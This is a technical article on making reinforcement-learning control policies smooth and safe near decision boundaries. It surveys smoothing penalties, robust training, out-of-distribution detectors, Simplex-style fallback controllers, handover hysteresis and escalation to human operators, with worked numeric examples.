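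This penalty on differences between consecutive actions provably also makes actions more alike in different states that lead to the same next state. Suppose the average squared distance between the actions in these earlier states and the action in the shared next state is 0.01. The variance of the earlier actions is then at most 0.01, because variance is never larger than the average squared distance from any fixed point. The average squared distance between two of them drawn independently is twice the variance, so it is at most 0.02. Nearby states often share possible next states, so their actions should become more alike too, and in the paper's experiments the policies did become less sensitive to sensor noise.

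When Ahn and colleagues compared the two penalties at equal smoothness, the penalty on successive actions preserved much more return under strong smoothing. The obstacle task suggests a reason. A good policy steers away from the centre line on both sides, so few recorded steps cross it, and the penalty on successive actions hardly affects the switch there. The penalty on nearby states compares positions on opposite sides of the line and makes their actions more similar. But by the same reasoning, the penalty on successive actions would also leave in place a spurious boundary beside the usual path.

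Averaging the penalty can also leave a sharp switch in place. Suppose a training batch has 256 pairs of nearby states, and only one straddles a jump in the action. An ordinary average gives that pair 0.4% of the weight. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, replace the average with a formula that gives exponentially more weight to the worst pairs. If the penalty is 1 for the pair at the jump and 0.01 for each of the others, almost all the weight goes to the pair at the jump. The formula works only if training has sampled states near the jump.

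### Networks with limited steepness

Developers can also limit the Lipschitz constant through the network's design. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch a difference between inputs. If three layers each stretch it by at most a factor of 2, and the functions between them don't stretch it, the whole network stretches it by at most a factor of 8. Unlike a training penalty, this limit holds for every input, including those far outside the training data.

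A single limit on the network's steepness for all inputs can prevent the policy from reacting quickly where it needs to. The LipsNet design instead learns a limit that varies with the state. It calculates the steepness at the current input and rescales the output to match the limit, which adds computation every time the controller acts. Because the limit is learned, it may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

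LipsNet and its successor, LipsNet++, have had mixed results. Kwak and Hwang found that adding their own penalty to LipsNet lowered the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, by 55% for a one-legged hopping robot and 47% for a two-legged walker, so LipsNet alone had left a lot of jitter. Ahn and colleagues tested LipsNet++, which limits steepness during training. It reduced the return on four of five tasks with PPO but did better with SAC.

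### Smoothing the values that train the policy

In TD3 and SAC, a network called the *critic* estimates action values, and the policy learns to output the action that the critic values most. A policy can therefore be jittery because the critic's preferred action keeps moving. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, calculate how fast it moves. At the peak of Q(s, a), the slope with respect to the action is zero. Differentiating this condition for a one-dimensional state and action gives

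da\*/ds = −Q_sa / Q_aa

where a\* is the preferred action, Q_sa measures how quickly the slope changes with the state, and Q_aa measures how sharply the peak curves. If |Q_sa| is at most M and the peak's curvature is at least μ, the Lipschitz constant is at most M/μ.

Lee and colleagues add penalties to the critic that keep its slope with respect to the action steady between similar states and stop its peak from becoming flat. A flatter peak makes the preferred action more sensitive to changes in the state. If the critic is Q(s, a) = 2sa − 2a², the preferred action is s/2, so a change of 0.01 in the state moves it by 0.005. With a much flatter peak, such as Q(s, a) = 2sa − 0.05a², the preferred action is 20s, and the same change moves it by 0.2.

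The formula requires a single peak that moves smoothly. Without the penalties, the critic had the required curvature in only 14% to 47% of visited states on five of the six tasks. The penalties raised that share to 64% to 100%.

If a critic has two peaks, the preferred action can jump even when neither peak moves. For example, steering left may be worth slightly more than steering right until a small change in the state reverses their order. *POISE* (2026) found this in ordinary TD3 critics, whose preferred action jumped between several ridges from one step to the next. Its method penalizes moving the preferred action according to how much value the policy would lose by keeping the old one. For the hopping robot, training with this penalty left a single ridge on the slice of actions examined, and the preferred action moved 3.7 times less per step.

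This probably removes needless switches in a hopping robot. In front of an obstacle, however, passing on the left and passing on the right are both good options, and merging them could produce a policy that steers straight at the obstacle.

### Tests outside the training conditions

The five 2026 papers used overlapping sets of simulated tasks for training. Kobayashi and Yamanaka measured smoothness by the squared change between successive actions, and the others used versions of the smoothness score.

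| Paper | Smoothness | Return | Tests under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and Hwang | 43% better on average with PPO, 28% with SAC | Mostly similar or higher, but 7% lower for the hopping robot with PPO | None in the main experiments |
| Lee and colleagues | 13% to 78% better with TD3 | Higher on five of six tasks with TD3 | Sensor noise up to 10% of each reading's normal spread |
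| Kobayashi and Yamanaka | Better on all three main tasks with both algorithms | Mostly higher, but fell for a four-legged walker as smoothing increased | Small sensor noise, and a real four-legged robot with harsher commands |
| Ahn and colleagues | 63% better on average | At least as high in all ten comparisons | Sensor noise up to 50% of the normal spread, and a real robot arm |
| *POISE* | 5.9 times better on average with TD3 | 14% higher for a four-legged walker, 11% lower for the hopping robot | Sensor noise, held actions and delayed observations |

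The robot arm gives the clearest evidence that smoothing can help after a shift. In simulation, policies trained with plain PPO, CAPS and the method of Ahn and colleagues all reached within 10 cm of the target every time. On the real arm, they succeeded on 3, 18 and 26 of 36 targets, respectively. The plain PPO policy oscillated too much to stay near the target. However, only one policy per method was tested on the real arm. Smoother motion also did not make the arm accurate, since the policies came within 5 cm of only 1, 0 and 6 targets.

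*POISE* also made simulated robots hold each action for four steps, which they had not done in training. Its policies lost 42% of their return for the hopping robot and 34% for the two-legged walker, while the other methods lost between 81% and 100%. In a video by Kobayashi and Yamanaka, a robot running their smoothed policy stayed upright under sudden sideways commands that made it fall under the original policy, but they don't report a failure rate for this test.

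None of these tests deliberately moved a policy into states that training had never reached and recorded its actions along the way. The tests show that smoother policies often tolerate noise and changes in the robot's dynamics, but we don't know whether these policies have fewer misplaced boundaries at the edge of the training distribution.

The effects on return are also less certain than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues report that their method raised the hopping robot's return from 3,056 to 3,305. When *POISE* retrained the same method with different seeds, the return fell from 3,595 to 2,840. *POISE* used the test runs to choose the strength of its penalty for each task. With a single strength chosen on separate runs, the hopping robot's return was 26% below the original policy's, instead of 11%. Ahn and colleagues chose the smoothest settings that kept the return close to the original,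 but used published settings for most competing methods, which may favour their own method.

### What smoothing costs

Suppose a car should steer at −0.3 radians on one side of an obstacle's centre line and +0.3 radians on the other. If the steering can change by at most 10 radians per metre of sideways position, the switch occupies a strip at least 0.6/10 metres, or 6 cm, wide. Every starting position in that strip gets a command between the two correct ones. If starting positions are spread evenly over 3 m of road, at least 2% of them are affected. Halving the limit to 5 radians per metre doubles the minimum width to 12 cm and the minimum share to 4%.

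A penalty sets no fixed limit, so training settles on a compromise between smoothness and reward. Suppose the steering changes evenly by Δ across a strip of width w, on a road of width W, and every start in the strip leads to a crash that costs C. The average cost of crashes is Cw/W. Suppose the penalty is λ times the squared difference in steering between positions a small distance d apart. Inside the strip this difference is Δd/w, so the average penalty is about

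λ · (w/W) · (Δd/w)² = λΔ²d²/(wW)

The sum of the two costs is smallest when the strip's width is w = Δd√(λ/C). With Δ = 0.6, d = 1 cm, C = 1 and λ = 100, the strip is 6 cm wide. Raising λ to 400 widens it to 12 cm.

The average return can hide crashes inside the strip. If the smoother policy earns 3% more on the 98% of starts outside the strip and zero return inside it, its average is still about 1% higher than before. A developer who chose the strength of the penalty by average return would therefore prefer the smoother policy despite the crashes.

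Smoothing does much less harm where in-between actions are acceptable. For example, a car can brake gently as fog thickens. But if its switch is centred on x = 4.5 instead of 6, smoothing only spreads the braking around 4.5. Some tasks also need fast reactions even without an obstacle. Kwak and Hwang suggest that their hopping robot lost return because the penalty smoothed its actions where they needed to change rapidly. The mixture policies described earlier avoid part of the problem by keeping each candidate action smooth while allowing jumps between candidates.

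### Training against perturbed observations

CAPS compares each state with a random neighbour, but random changes rarely point towards a boundary when the input has many dimensions. If an observation contains 100 numbers, a random change of length 1 typically moves it by only about 0.1 in any particular direction. It would cross a flat boundary 0.3 away less than once in 500 tries. Adversarial training looks for the harmful direction instead:

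1. Take a state from the training data.
2. Search within a small distance for the change to the observation that alters the policy's output most.
3. Update the policy so that its output changes less.

Ahn and colleagues describe SR²L, a method that performs this search by taking repeated gradient steps during every policy update. According to Mysore and colleagues, its developers reported higher rewards and better robustness to noise but did not measure whether the policy's actions were smoother.

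If the search region is too large, training can encourage the wrong action. In the fog example, training at x = 4 with changes of up to 1 would encourage the car to continue until x = 5, which is correct. With changes of up to 3, it would encourage the car to continue until x = 7, although braking is better beyond 6. A developer would have to know roughly where the correct boundary is to choose a safe size.

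*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a possible side effect of robust training in Atari agents. The paper tracks a policy's *unstable directions*, the input changes to which its decisions are most sensitive, across states and over time. Agents trained with state-of-the-art robust methods had different unstable directions from ordinary agents, and their instability oscillated much more over time. Robust training seems to have moved some of the sensitivity to other directions instead of removing it.

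This finding concerns sensitivity to tiny changes, so it does not show that the robust agents failed more often in play. It means developers should search again for harmful changes after robust training, because those that affected the old policy may no longer reveal the new policy's weaknesses.

Perturbing the observations also gives the agent little experience of distant states, which may be why it did not help Lan and colleagues' humanoids take over from other agents.

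### Adding experience from rare states

The most direct way to correct a boundary is to collect data on both sides of it. A developer can vary the simulator's settings, such as friction, lighting or fog density, or start more episodes in rare conditions. If dense fog occurs in one episode in 1,000, starting 5% of episodes in dense fog gives the agent about 50 times as much experience of it. As long as the agent can observe everything relevant, the extra episodes don't change which action is best in any state. A network with limited capacity may still get a little worse in common states as it gets better in rare ones.

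Developers can also start training episodes from states where the policy has failed, as Eniser and colleagues did with bug states. The added starting states need enough variety, since Lan and colleagues' humanoids got worse when these states came from only one other agent.

*Catastrophe replay* stores recorded failures separately and includes some in later training batches. In the earlier replay-buffer example, reserving one of the 32 places in each batch would give the agent a dense-fog transition in every update, instead of about one every 3,000 updates. This should help with the forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong.

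Replaying failures more often than successes can make an agent more cautious without improving its average reward. Suppose braking earns 5, while continuing earns 10 on 99% of attempts and −100 on the other 1%, for an average of 8.9. If the agent replays each failure ten times as often as each success, failures make up about 9% of its sample, and its estimate for continuing falls to about −0.1. It then always brakes, which prevents the failures but lowers its average reward from 8.9 to 5. Giving each replayed failure a tenth of the weight of a success would correct the estimate.

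Even a useful correction may barely change the average reward, so a developer should count failures in the rare condition separately.

*Intrinsic fear* uses a second network to predict whether a catastrophe is likely within the next few steps. During training, the agent subtracts λF(s′) from its target for an action, where F(s′) is the predicted danger in the next state. Suppose λ is 10 and the predicted danger after continuing at x = 4 is 0.3. The value of continuing falls from 6 to 3, which is below the 4 for braking, so the car brakes. This penalty can last as long as the danger network still classifies its training examples correctly. But the network also has to generalize from rare data, and if it predicts danger in a safe state, it would make the policy switch actions in the wrong place.

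### Widening the action gap

Errors are less likely to reverse the order of two actions whose estimated values are further apart. Bellemare and colleagues study changes to the learning target that widen this gap while preserving the optimal action. One of them, *advantage learning*, subtracts α(V(s) − Q(s, a)) from the usual target, where V(s) is the value of the best action in state s and α is between 0 and 1. The best action has Q(s, a) = V(s), so its target stays the same.

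When exact learning has settled, every other action satisfies

Q(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − α(V\*(s) − Q(s, a))

where Q\* and V\* are the ordinary optimal values. Solving this gives V\*(s) − Q(s, a) = (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times as large.

In the fog example, the gap at x = 4 grows from 2 to 20, and the correct boundary stays at x = 6. The steep and shallow lines from earlier put the switch at 5.33 and 7. If their errors in the value of "continue" stay the same size, the switches move to 5.92 and 6.08. But if the errors grow tenfold too, the switches stay at 5.33 and 7.

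Agents trained with these targets generally scored higher in tests on 60 Atari games. The method is also consistent with the finding that wider gaps between action values reduced policy churn. Neither result shows that the method places the boundaries between actions better where data are missing. The method also adds no information about which action is best there.

### Becoming cautious where estimates disagree

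Training can also make a policy act more randomly where it is uncertain, as Hussing and colleagues' algorithm does where two value networks disagree. This avoids a confident mistake but can lower the reward. At x = 8 in the fog example, choosing between continuing and braking with equal probability earns 3 on average, while always braking earns 4.

A more cautious rule trains several value networks and chooses the action with the highest average estimate minus β times the standard deviation of the estimates. In the fog example, the three lines for "continue" have slopes of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, so their standard deviation is 0.163(x − 2). The estimate for "brake" is 4 in all three cases. With β = 2, the cautious estimate for "continue" is about 8 − 1.33(x − 2), and the car brakes at x = 5. It loses up to 1 by braking early, but avoids the late switch at x = 7 that the shallow line would have caused.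 With β = 5, it would brake at x = 4.2 and lose up to 1.8.

This works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong, but networks trained on the same data can share an error. For example, their estimates may all drift back towards a training average that favours continuing. The rule also favours whichever action has the most certain estimate, so if the car had practised braking much less than continuing, it could drive on into the fog.

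## What can a running system do when it enters such a region?

A running system can monitor its inputs and actions for signs of trouble, then slow down, hand control to a simpler controller or signal a person for help. Current monitors are better at detecting unfamiliar situations than at predicting when the policy will choose a wrong action. When danger is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms, and some alarms come too late for any response to work.

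### What a monitor can measure

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unlike the training data the present input is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can use several kinds of evidence:

- **Density.** How common was this state in training? A simple measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from the average training state in units of the data's normal spread. If the training fog was spread evenly from 0 to 4, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation about 1.15, so fog of density 5 is at a distance of 2.6.
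- **Transitions.** Did the last action have the expected effect? A network predicts the next state, and a large error suggests a change such as ice on a road that looks dry.
- **Disagreement.** Do several networks trained on the same data make different predictions?

A monitor can also watch the policy itself, for example for a small estimated action gap or an action that keeps changing.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on a recent benchmark, OOD-RL-Bench. They trained ten policies for each of six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft, making a humanoid walk and playing Breakout. In faulty episodes, the fault began a third of the way through. The main comparison covered sensor noise, missing readings, a shift in all readings and a stuck actuator.

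The table shows five of the detectors. Separation is roughly the chance that a faulty step scores higher than a comparable fault-free step, so a separation of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The delays are measured at a threshold that raises an alarm on about 5% of fault-free steps.

| Detector | Separation | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
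| ACTI, the new transition-based detector | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM, an earlier transition-based detector | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Disagreement between transition models | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Kernel density, a more flexible density estimate | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |

The ACTI detector uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state to the current one. ACTI compares how well the two predictions fit, measures how far this comparison is from its usual value at that point in an episode, and averages that distance over the last 20 steps. A version without the backward network distinguished faulty steps about as well and raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it.

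ACTI did less well when the fault was a delay in the observations. Its separation fell to about 0.68 in the spacecraft task and Breakout, probably because a reading from a few steps ago still looks normal.

Older results for such detectors may be too optimistic. Scores tend to drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late steps with early ones can make drift look like a fault. When Mittag and colleagues compared steps this way in fault-free runs, 8 of the 15 detectors, including ACTI, appeared to detect faults. The results in the table avoid this problem because each faulty step is compared with the same step of a matching fault-free run.

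The benchmark measures how well detectors find faults, not whether the policy chooses a wrong action or is close to a switching boundary. It also adds three of the four main faults to recordings of finished runs, so the policy never reacted to those faults.

In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use disagreement between critics, the networks that estimate action values, to decide whether a policy needs more training. The critics learn normally on data from a simulator's standard settings. On data from more varied settings, training penalizes each critic for staying close to its usual learning target, which should make the critics disagree there. The developers then measure the disagreement on a small dataset from the environment where they plan to use the policy. If it is above a threshold,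 they widen the simulator's settings and continue training.

Danesh and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and a four-legged robot, and report that it reliably detected unfamiliar conditions. They use it to decide whether a policy is ready for deployment. A running system could calculate the same disagreement between critics at every step, but that use would need separate testing. The critics could still make similar errors, because the penalty pushes each one away from its own target and not directly away from the others.

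A system that monitors its policy's confidence can switch to a fallback too often or too rarely. In *RSCA*, Li studies a system that switches between a fast policy and a slower planner. When randomness in the policy's choices triggered the switch to the planner, a partly trained policy remained so random that the system stayed with the planner in 99.5% of episodes. A fully trained policy can remain confident in conditions where it fails.

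### Unfamiliar states and unstable states

A state can be unfamiliar, near a switching boundary, or both. The steep-line car from the fog example, which starts braking at x = 5.33, shows how the two conditions differ.

| Situation | Familiar? | Near a boundary? | Is the action right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, fog density 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Obstacle ahead, car 1 cm from the centre line | yes | yes | yes, if the car keeps to one side |
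| Fog density 5.4 | no | yes | no, the car brakes too early |
| Fog density 9 | no | no | yes, the car brakes |

A density monitor raises an alarm for the fog at x = 5.4 and x = 9 but misses the obstacle. A monitor that flags small action gaps detects the obstacle and the fog at x = 5.4, and correctly raises no alarm for the fog at x = 9. But it can miss mistakes further from the boundary. If the car also overestimates the value of braking as 5, it starts braking at x = 4.5. By x = 5.5 its estimated gap has grown to 1.2, so the monitor raises no alarm, although continuing is still better.

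A monitor could instead compare the actions that several networks would choose. The three fitted lines from earlier give different actions only between x = 5.33 and x = 7, which is exactly where at least one of them is wrong. This monitor wouldn't flag harmless fog at 5 or dense fog at 9, but it would miss any error that all the networks share. The disagreement monitor in Mittag and colleagues' comparison measures differences in predicted states, so its results don't show how well comparing actions would work.

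### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 0.1% of steps are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe steps. In a million steps, 1,000 are dangerous and 950 of them trigger an alarm. The other 999,000 steps produce 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are real.

At ACTI's false-alarm rate of 12.8%, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. The rate would have to fall to 0.1% for about half of the alarms to be real.

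Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a controller that acts 20 times a second would have a false alarm every five seconds on average. Requiring two alarms in a row would help most if errors at successive steps were independent. The monitor would then still catch 90% of dangerous steps, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01%, and 90% of alarms would be real. The actual improvement would be much smaller because errors usually come in runs. For example, a patch of harmless but unusual fog can keep the score high for hundreds of steps.

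The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Slowing down slightly for a second does little harm, but stopping on a motorway can cause a crash. It therefore makes sense to use mild responses when the evidence is weak and save drastic ones for strong evidence.

### How much time is left to act

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the response to work. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 30 m away and needs 25 m to stop, so it must start braking within 5 m, or a quarter of a second. If its detector takes 11 steps to raise the alarm, at 20 steps a second, the car travels 11 m before it brakes and hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

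Errors can also grow while the detector gathers evidence. For the walker whose small differences grew by 17% per step, an 11-step delay would make an error almost six times as large.

Detectors can respond faster by averaging over fewer steps, but this makes them less accurate. At a medium fault severity, reducing ACTI's averaging window from 20 steps to one cut the delay from 6.2 steps to 2.2, while separation fell from 0.969 to 0.929.

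A supervisor can also calculate how much time it has left to act. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a monitor for robots working at the limits of their performance. It forecasts the robot's motion and finds the first moment at which changing the control mode could no longer bring the robot back within its safe limits. The change takes a known time, and the supervisor must complete it before that moment. The calculation is only as accurate as the forecast.

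### Responses that keep the policy in control

The simplest response is to hold the last action for a few steps, which removes a brief spurious switch. In the fog example, holding "continue" is correct at x = 5.4 but a mistake at x = 6.5. Holding an action is also risky for a robot that needs constant corrections to stay upright.

Limiting how fast the action can change is less drastic. If the brake pedal can move by at most a tenth of its range per step, a spurious command that lasts two steps presses it only 20% of the way. But a necessary emergency stop then takes ten steps to reach full braking, which adds about 5 m to the stopping distance at 20 m/s and 20 steps a second. When the car could pass an obstacle on either side, a limit on steering can also hold it between the two correct actions for too long.

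The system can sometimes return to conditions it knows. A car can't make the fog thinner, but it can drive more slowly or turn back. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* describes a supervisor with four modes:

1. In normal running, the robot follows its learned planner.
2. In the warning mode, the supervisor lowers the permitted speed.
3. If the robot gets too close to its safety limit or its position estimate becomes inconsistent, it brakes.
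4. After braking, it goes to a fixed inspection site instead of its original goal.

Once the supervisor enters the last mode, it stays there, so a brief improvement in the readings does not send the robot back to its task. A robot that brakes because it has lost track of its position has to work out where it is before it can drive to the site.

### Handing over to a fallback controller

The *Simplex* design combines a high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler *fallback controller* that developers have verified. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies this design to neural networks. The fallback has a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. Before each action, a supervisor checks whether the policy's choice would take the system outside this region in the next step. If so, the fallback takes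 over.

This check does not need an out-of-distribution detector because it blocks only dangerous actions, whether or not the input is familiar. But it covers only the hazards that developers have specified. For example, a car that brakes too early in fog might never leave the states from which it can recover, so the supervisor would not correct it.

In one of Phan and colleagues' tests, a simulated rover had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. The supervisor adds a safety margin of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for anything that sticks out between two sensors, so at top speed it hands control to the fallback if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The fallback brakes, turns the rover to a safe heading and drives on until there is more room.

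In the original Simplex design, the fallback then stays in control, which is safe but may leave the task unfinished. Phan and colleagues return control to the policy once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The gap between this distance and the one that triggers the fallback guarantees at least four steps before another handover. For systems without such a simple distance, they simulate the policy for several steps and return control only if it would not trigger the fallback again.

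Their supervisor also retrains the policy while the fallback is in control. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and controlled the rover for about 71,000 steps in total. The researchers then tested the policy without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining reduced runs with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and raised runs that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller on a new course.

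A fallback can make training worse if it hides the policy's mistakes. In a pole-balancing task, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the policy on the replacement. The resulting policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, while policies that were instead penalized for such actions proposed none.

The safety guarantee also depends on the model used to calculate the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) calculated these regions with a simplified model, then tested the controller in a more realistic simulator. The system broke its safety limit when the supervisor predicted five or fewer steps ahead, but stayed within it when the supervisor predicted ten or more. In these tests, the longer forecast compensated for errors in the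 model by giving the fallback more time.

### From detector to handover in a particle accelerator

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses an out-of-distribution detector to trigger the handover. In its simulated particle accelerator, a learned policy sets the strengths of 22 magnets that keep a beam narrow. The magnets stayed in fixed positions during training, but in the test one gradually moved by up to 1 m along the beamline, which made the beam swell and could drive it into the pipe wall.

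The fallback is *extremum seeking*, which keeps making small changes to the magnet strengths and follows those that improve the measured beam quality. It needs no model of the accelerator, so it can adapt when a magnet moves. But it is slow with 22 magnets and may settle on a mediocre setting. At each step, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It measures the beam's width and slope in two directions at 4,000 points, which gives 16,000 numbers.
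2. A neural network compresses these into three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The network learned to do this from 680,000 ordinary beam profiles.
3. The supervisor calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the ordinary profiles. Saxena and Scheinker assume a standard bell curve in each direction, so this is z₁² + z₂² + z₃².
4. If the result is at most a threshold τ, the policy stays in control. Otherwise, extremum seeking takes over, starting from the magnet strengths that the policy recommends.

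For example, if the three numbers are 1, 2 and 2, the squared distance is 9. This is above a threshold of τ = 7.8, so the supervisor would switch to extremum seeking. If the bell-curve assumption holds, this threshold would also send about 5% of ordinary profiles to the fallback.

Saxena and Scheinker compared 8,192 ordinary profiles with 128 from the run with the moving magnet. As the magnet moved, the profiles left the cloud of ordinary ones along a clear path. Most profiles near the centre of the cloud had distances of about 2 to 4, and those with the most drift had distances of about 5 to 6. The squares of the larger distances are about 25 to 36, far above the handover threshold of 7.8. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the reported values are already squared. If they are, even the largest would be too small to trigger a handover.

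The study shows that the detector responds to the drift, but it does not show that the handover would save the beam. Saxena and Scheinker do not report a chosen threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay, and they leave tests of the complete controller to future work.

Two details of the design would also need testing. The ordinary profiles came from random changes to an expert's magnet setting, not from the policy's training runs, so the detector may flag profiles that the policy handles well or accept others that it handles badly. Extremum seeking also starts from the policy's recommendation, even though the supervisor has just classified the policy as unreliable.

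### When the handover itself chatters

A supervisor that uses the same threshold to switch away from the policy and back to it can chatter, just as a policy can at its own boundary. If the true score is exactly at the threshold and independent noise puts each reading above or below it with equal probability, the system changes controllers at about half of all steps. In the accelerator, each handover could restart extremum seeking from the policy's recommendation, so this slow search might never make progress.

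The usual remedy is hysteresis, as with two learned policies, but here it uses two thresholds on the score. For example, the supervisor could hand over control when the score rises above 10 and return it only when the score falls below 7.

Li tested a different remedy on a simulated pole balanced on a cart. Greater disagreement among several models of the system's dynamics favoured the planner over the fast policy. Li calls the method hysteresis, but it smooths the disagreement signal over time. At each step, the gate's new value is 90% of its old value plus 10% of the new reading, and the mode changes when the gate crosses 0.5. Starting from 0, one false reading raises the gate to at most 0.1, and a change of mode takes at least seven high readings in a row.

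When the observations used for the score were very noisy but the controllers still received the true state, smoothing reduced the average number of mode changes per episode from 25.1 to 1.0. The average without smoothing is uncertain because the number varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 101 at low gravity. Smoothing did not noticeably change the failure rate in this test.

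The count may also understate how often the system switched controllers. Li's gate sets the probability of using the planner, so when that probability is near 0.5, the system can alternate between controllers at random without recording a change of mode.

Smoothing also delayed necessary switches. In a separate test without noise, 20% of episodes at the highest gravity failed with smoothing and none without it. Elsewhere, Li reports an extra failure rate of about 3% in extreme conditions. The manuscript also has unresolved references to its own figures and tables, so the 96% figure needs an independent test.

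Other ways to reduce chattering have limits too. A supervisor can require a minimum time between switches, but de Priester and Sanfelice note that a fixed minimum does not guarantee that measurement noise won't cause chattering. Hysteresis is not always needed. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, it had no systematic effect on how well the system followed its path. The supervisor in that study switched fallbacks only if this would shorten the recovery, which already prevented rapid switching.

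### Returning control without repeating the mistake

A slower cycle can occur even without noise. The fallback brings the system back to familiar conditions, the policy takes over and makes the same mistake, and the fallback has to step in again. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) prevents this by requiring the fallback to make up for the harm done by the policy's last action.

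The supervisor uses a progress score that falls to zero at the goal. It judges an action after measuring the result, so a bad action can raise the score before the fallback takes over. Suppose a bad action can raise the score by at most 2. If the fallback lowers the score by only 1 before returning control, the robot can end up further from its goal after every cycle. If the fallback must lower the score by 3, each handover starts at least 1 point lower than the last. With a maximum score of 10, there can be at most 11 handovers before the robot reaches its goal.

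The researchers compared the two versions in 20 matched simulations. With the repayment rule, the robot reached its goal in all 20, and the fallback returned control 320 times. Without the rule, the robot reached its goal in 18, and the fallback returned control 796 times, including 742 times before the fallback had made up for the harm. The other two runs stopped because the supervisor found no permitted way to continue, which doesn't necessarily mean the robot was in danger.

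The learned policy and the fallback each reached the goal in all 20 simulations when used alone. The comparison therefore suggests that returning control too early can interfere with a task, but it does not suggest that combining the controllers works better than using just one.

Shahna and colleagues also tested the full system on a 6,000 kg robot, with the supervisor checking it every 50 milliseconds. In 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground, the fallback took control eight times and returned it each time. Their proof requires exact measurements and reliable limits on the robot's behaviour, which they did not verify for the real machine.

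### When the fallback is unsafe too

A fallback can be safe in general but unsafe in the state where it takes over. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a rover, but a car that stops in fog with traffic close behind can cause a collision. A walking robot may fall if it suddenly stops moving.

In Phan and colleagues' artificial pancreas, the fallback can't undo the controller's actions. The controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and too much insulin makes blood sugar dangerously low. The fallback can only switch off the pump, because it can't remove insulin that the patient has already received. The supervisor therefore has to check before every dose whether blood sugar would stay above the safe minimum if the pump were switched off afterward.

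Developers should test the fallback from the states in which it would take over, not just from ordinary starting states. Shahna and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback's success alone does not show that it can recover after the learned policy has been in control. A controller can perform very differently from takeover states than from ordinary starting states, as Lan and colleagues' humanoids did when they took over from other agents.

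A system can also have more than one fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* tests two controllers, one that can recover from a wider range of states and one that drives faster. The supervisor starts with the first and changes to the faster one once the state allows. If the system is outside every recoverable region, for example because someone has stepped in front of it, no handover can guarantee safety.

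### Asking a person

A person can help most when the system can wait safely. A warehouse robot can usually stop and ask which way to go, and a software agent can ask before it deletes a database, since nothing gets worse while it waits. A car at 20 m/s, however, travels 100 m in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to look up, understand the problem and take the wheel, so it needs an automatic fallback for that time.

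False alarms also limit how much people can help. If 100 robots each raise one false alarm an hour, and each alarm takes two minutes to check, the checks take 200 minutes of work every hour. That requires at least four operators, even if the alarms are evenly spaced. If several robots enter the same fog at once, some will wait much longer for an operator.

A system that asks an operator for help needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. It could move to a safe place and stay there, or cancel a planned action that it couldn't undo. If it instead carried out the policy's original choice after a time limit, the request for help would be pointless whenever the operator was too busy to respond.
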